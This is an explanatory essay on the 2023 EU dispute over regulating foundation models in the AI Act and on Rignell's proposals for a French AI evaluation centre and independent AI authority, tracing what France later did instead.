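The Future of Life Institute had made a stronger economic argument in 2022, drawing on work by ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI. If the developers of general-purpose systems have no duties, the companies that build on them must do all the compliance work. Small companies might find this impossible and lose access to the best technology. Nearly all the developers were American or Chinese, so rules for them would reduce the work for hundreds of European businesses. Rignell didn't use this argument, although it supports his call for regulation even if Europe can't build a rival to OpenAI.

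## The foundation model dispute, the final law and his plan for a French AI authority

Rignell's *AI: The Balancing Act Between Technological Advancement and Global Governance* appeared on 28 July 2023, while the Parliament and the Council were negotiating the final law. He argued that governments now had three aims that were hard to combine: leading in AI technology, leading in the rules for it, and taking precautions against systems whose behaviour nobody could reliably evaluate. This trilemma, as he called it, applied mainly to the United States and China, but also to Britain and some EU countries, "France in particular".

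Governments had usually put technology first and treated regulation and safety research as obstacles, but Rignell thought this was changing. The United States had no real plans to regulate AI, yet five of the nine priorities in its May 2023 AI strategy concerned safety and security. Britain had set aside £100 million for a task force on safe foundation models.

Rignell criticised France, saying President Macron's recent announcements suggested "a laissez-faire strategy" that aimed to close the technological gap rather than specialise in safety. The government had set aside €40 million for shared resources such as pre-trained models and databases, and was planning an international competition on general-purpose AI. Rignell accepted that France needed such measures to avoid depending on a few American and Chinese companies, but he called them largely defensive and thought it had little chance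 of catching up. He suggested using the €40 million to develop safety benchmarks and turning the competition into one for *safe* general-purpose AI.

He proposed that France resolve the trilemma by leading in the development and testing of safe foundation models, which would serve all three aims. He didn't explain how France could test models that foreign companies controlled, but he partly addressed this in January 2024. His warning about implementation proved well founded. He wrote that European rules without adequate tools for evaluating AI systems would "greatly stifle innovation", and lawmakers later postponed the high-risk rules largely because the standards weren't ready.

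### What France, Germany and Italy proposed

In June 2023, the Parliament voted to put duties on the developers of foundation models. The Parliament and the Spanish Council presidency then proposed a tiered approach, with stricter rules for "high-impact" models (Bareis, 2023). At a Council working group meeting on 9 November, several governments objected to any regulation of foundation models. The Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early (Tech Policy Press, *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*).

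On 18 November 2023, Italy, France and Germany, the EU's three largest economies, circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They argued that the risks come from how people apply AI, not from the technology itself. They could therefore accept rules for general-purpose AI systems, but they opposed "un-tested norms" for the underlying models and any division of those models into tiers.

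The governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document that explains how a model works and what its capabilities and limits are. They suggested that the card cover the model's size, intended use, studies of bias, and the results of red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report developers that broke the code, and the body would publish suspected violations.

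Developers would have faced no sanctions at first. If they repeatedly broke the transparency requirements during an observation period and failed to correct the breaches, the EU could have studied what went wrong and then designed a system of penalties. These penalties would have covered only transparency, so a developer that accurately described a poorly secured model would probably not have been penalised.

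The governments' main reason was economic. They wanted European companies to compete in the "global race of AI" and thought unnecessary administrative burdens would hold them back. *AI Act at risk* (2023), a note by the law firm Taylor Wessing, attributes their position to pressure from domestic AI companies. Willison (2023) quotes Arthur Mensch of Mistral, a French model developer, who called foundation models an "engine" that lawmakers couldn't regulate apart from its use. Mensch compared them with the programming language C, which governments don't regulate even though they ban malware that can be written in it.

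Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called the joint paper a U-turn. France had changed its position greatly but not completely. In 2022 it had proposed applying most of the high-risk requirements to developers of general-purpose systems, and in 2023 it still accepted some regulation of those systems. But the 2022 text did not distinguish systems from models, so it could have imposed binding duties on a company like Mistral that the 2023 paper would have removed.

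### The objections

Fourteen AI specialists, including Yoshua Bengio and Raja Chatila, replied in *Le Monde* on 27 November with *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle* ("Giving up an ambitious legal framework for AI") (Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe, 2023). They argued that the three governments would hurt the industry they meant to protect. They said that foundation models were unreliable and that even their designers didn't understand exactly how they worked. If the law covered only finished systems, French manufacturers that built on these models would be held responsible for faults they hadn't caused and couldn't repair, while the models' developers escaped responsibility.

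This is also the best reply to Mensch's comparison, because a programmer can read and correct a C program, but a company that rents access to a model cannot read or correct the model. Bengio and colleagues preferred the Parliament's text, which required full documentation for companies further down the chain and regular tests by independent experts. They thought compliance would show customers that they could trust new European developers. That benefit is more speculative, because it depends on customers paying more for a compliant model.

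The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* includes a telecoms comparison that supports regulating models too. Some participants saw a foundation model as a kind of wholesale component that regulators should cover along with the rest of the production chain. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* rejected the claim that no other product is regulated at the model level, noting that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models.

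In the Table.Media interview *We should limit strict rules to the strongest AI models* (2023), Daniel Privitera, head of the German research centre KIRA, took a position between the two sides. He also warned that Europe would harm itself by letting American developers write their own rules.

Parliament co-rapporteur Brando Benifei said that negotiators might end the deadlock by leaving foundation models out of the text and dealing with them in later implementing acts, but that this was "not the desired scenario". Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that a technical meeting on 27 November brought no progress.

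There appears to be no interview in the French or English press in which Rignell discussed the dispute.

### The deal and Rignell's account of it

Negotiators reached a political agreement on the night of 8 to 9 December 2023. It kept binding duties for general-purpose AI models and added stricter ones for models with systemic risk, so the three governments lost on both of their main demands. They did get a role for a code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, but the duties remain in the law and the Commission can fine companies that break them. According to the French AI news site ActuIA, Mistral, OpenAI and Microsoft later fully supported the code, while Google and Anthropic signed with reservations.

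Rignell briefly reported the outcome in *Pour une autorité française de l'IA*, published the following month. Developers would have to meet transparency requirements about how they designed foundation models, and models with systemic risk would also face binding rules on evaluating and managing risk. His summary of the structure was fair, but it left out the duty to have a copyright policy, which ActuIA describes as a focal point of the dispute between AI developers and the creative industries.

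He wrote that Europe had chosen binding rules because it considered self-regulation by companies unsatisfactory, but didn't mention that the French government had opposed these rules and had asked for self-regulation two months earlier. His history also left out France's 2022 proposal, which he had praised in April 2023. France had made that proposal six months before ChatGPT appeared, but he now wrote that the EU had turned to general-purpose AI after ChatGPT, to move in the same direction as the United States and Britain.

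Rignell's view of the three governments' paper is unknown, but passages in his own paper lend some support to each side of the dispute. He wrote that risk evaluation is credible only if independent outsiders carry it out, and complained that AI companies decided the content of their own voluntary safety policies. Both points count against self-regulation. But he also wrote that China's rules on generative AI made innovation easier for developers of foundation models by applying only to companies that put products on the market, which is close to the three governments' argument.

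### Two thresholds for the largest models

Rignell compared the EU's threshold for systemic risk with the one in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The EU's stricter duties would have applied from 10^25 FLOP, which corresponded to the two or three most capable models of the time. The American threshold was 10^26, about ten times the figure for any existing model, so the order would have covered only future models.

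Suppose a developer trains a language model with 3×10^25 FLOP. The result is different on each side of the Atlantic:

| | EU AI Act | US order of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| The model's training compute | 3 times the threshold | 30% of the threshold |
| Result | Developer must notify the Commission, then assess and reduce risks | No duty to report the model to the government |
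| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Revoked by President Trump in January 2025 |

The American order required developers of models above its threshold to report on their training and safety tests, while the EU requires developers of models above its own threshold to reduce the risks they find.

Training compute is easy to measure but an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Rignell wrote that new abilities begin to appear at around 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, 100 to 1,000 times below the EU threshold. In April 2023 he wanted to classify systems by testing which tasks they could do, but he later reported the compute threshold without criticising it. Developers have since built much larger models, so the threshold now covers many more than two or three models. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

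*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* asks whether the deal departs from the original risk-based approach, which graded AI by its use. It does for these models, because a developer has the extra duties before anyone decides how to use the model. Rignell had asked for this in April 2023.

### An evaluation centre first

The rest of the January paper is about who in France would do the testing. At Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, France joined an agreement under which leading AI companies would let governments test their models before release. This partly answered the question Rignell had left open in July. He argued that France now had access to the models but no national body able to test them, whereas Britain, the United States and Singapore had each announced one.

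Rignell wanted an independent AI authority, but creating one would require a law, which would take time. He therefore proposed setting up an AI evaluation centre inside an existing organisation in the first half of 2024. He preferred the LNE, which already had about 15 people evaluating AI. Researchers from public institutes such as Inria and the CNRS would support them.

The centre would test the most capable models and inform the French security services about threats. It would also coordinate France's work on European and international standards and help companies comply with the AI Act. Rignell wanted at least 10 full-time staff for company support and 40 to 50 for evaluation, or 50 to 60 in all. If the LNE's existing team moved to the centre, France would have to find another 35 to 45 people.

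He gave no budget for the centre, but for comparison he cited Britain's £100 million a year for its AI Safety Institute. The LNE's entire budget was €12 million. He suggested that the centre could eventually cover part of its costs by selling evaluations, as the LNE did.

### Then an independent authority

Once parliament had passed a law, the authority would take over the centre's staff, budget and tasks, and would also become a regulator. It would supervise general-purpose AI directly and help existing regulators, such as those for health or finance, supervise AI with a specific use.

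Rignell wanted the French AI authority to be independent because governments have their own interest in staying at the forefront of AI. If it became hard to build more capable systems without increasing the risks, a government might play down those risks and cut spending on evaluation. He therefore rejected the model of ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, which is attached to the government. This is a strong argument, especially in a country that wants its own AI companies to catch up with foreign rivals.

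The proposed authority would have been less independent of industry, because it would have tested foreign companies' models while helping French companies with their compliance costs. Rignell presented the "financial and regulatory advantage" for French companies as a benefit, but it would have given foreign developers an easy reason to dispute a bad evaluation. Separate teams for testing and company support would have reduced the problem, but he didn't propose a formal separation.

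His plan also gave a French body work that the AI Act assigns to the Commission's AI Office. That office can also supervise a product such as ChatGPT when the same company makes both the model and the product. Rignell knew the AI Office would evaluate models but still wanted the French authority to regulate the large ones directly. He wrote before the EU had published the final wording, so the division of powers may not yet have been clear. A French authority would have been most useful for high-risk systems and for technical advice to the AI Office.

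### How he hoped to cut compliance costs

Rignell's first proposal for limiting the cost of the Act concerned standards, because a badly written standard could make compliance expensive without making AI safer. He expected the European standards bodies to do most of the work in 2024 and finish by 2025, which gave France little time to influence them. He wanted the centre to coordinate French contributions with AFNOR, the national standards body, and to keep in close contact with its American counterpart.

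He also wanted a regulatory sandbox that would go beyond legal advice and help start-ups throughout the process, from providing evaluation tools to putting them in contact with the bodies that certify high-risk systems. The centre would bring in private auditors and might later give reliable ones a label, as France already did for cybersecurity firms. It would also coordinate the regulators for personal data, cybersecurity, online content and telecommunications, so that companies didn't have to deal with each one separately. He thought good support could attract foreign companies, as the French financial regulator had done with a small team that handled applications from crypto firms.

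This support would shift some of the cost from companies to taxpayers, but shared tools and clearer advice could also reduce the total cost. Ten people could not support every French AI company, and Rignell didn't say how they would choose which ones to help. He consulted, among others, Igor Carron, co-chief executive of LightOn, the AI company that Rignell later joined.

### The comparison with nuclear safety

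Rignell took his example of a successful French authority from nuclear safety, where two bodies shared the work. The regulator, ASN, had a budget of €68 million, while IRSN, the institute that did research and gave technical support, had €288 million, about four times as much. He argued from these figures that most of the money should go to expertise rather than enforcement. He also thought the two bodies' international reputation had helped France's nuclear industry.

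He admitted that the comparison was limited and called it only an example. AI had no dedicated infrastructure in France and no comparable industrial base, and the sector was made up of many young companies doing different things. The nuclear regulator oversees a small number of large, fixed sites, while an AI regulator has to follow software that a company can change overnight or offer from abroad.

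His plan also differed from the nuclear example by putting evaluation and regulation in the same body. France did the same for nuclear safety in January 2025, when it merged ASN and IRSN.

### What France did instead

In early 2025 France set up INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, it coordinates ANSSI, Inria, the LNE and PEReN (a government team that analyses digital platforms), and its work covers security risks, performance testing and help with applying regulation. INESIA resembles the evaluation centre Rignell had proposed, and two of its four members are organisations he had named as the centre's core. But they were obvious candidates, and there is no evidence that his paper influenced the choice.

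The government created INESIA a year later than he wanted and without the independence he considered essential. INESIA has no new legal entity of its own, and the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security and a directorate of the economy ministry steer it jointly. It is therefore closer to the ANSSI model he had rejected.

France has not followed the second stage of his plan either. EU countries had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the AI Act. In September 2025, the French government proposed dividing the work among existing regulators, with the consumer protection agency as coordinator. On an undated page, HSF Kramer describes the decree naming them as still unfinished. These regulators already know their sectors, but a company whose product falls under several of them may face the fragmentation Rignell wanted to avoid.

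He had also hoped that France would use the global AI summit it was hosting to reach a "Paris Agreement on AI". By the summit in February 2025, the French government had other priorities. GZERO Media's *France puts the AI in laissez faire* reports that Macron announced $113 billion of AI investment there and called for simpler rules.

The standards have fallen furthest behind his expectations, with all but one still unfinished in October 2026. Until the others appear, advisers in even a well-staffed French sandbox can help a start-up organise its data and documentation but cannot tell it which tests will earn a presumption of conformity.
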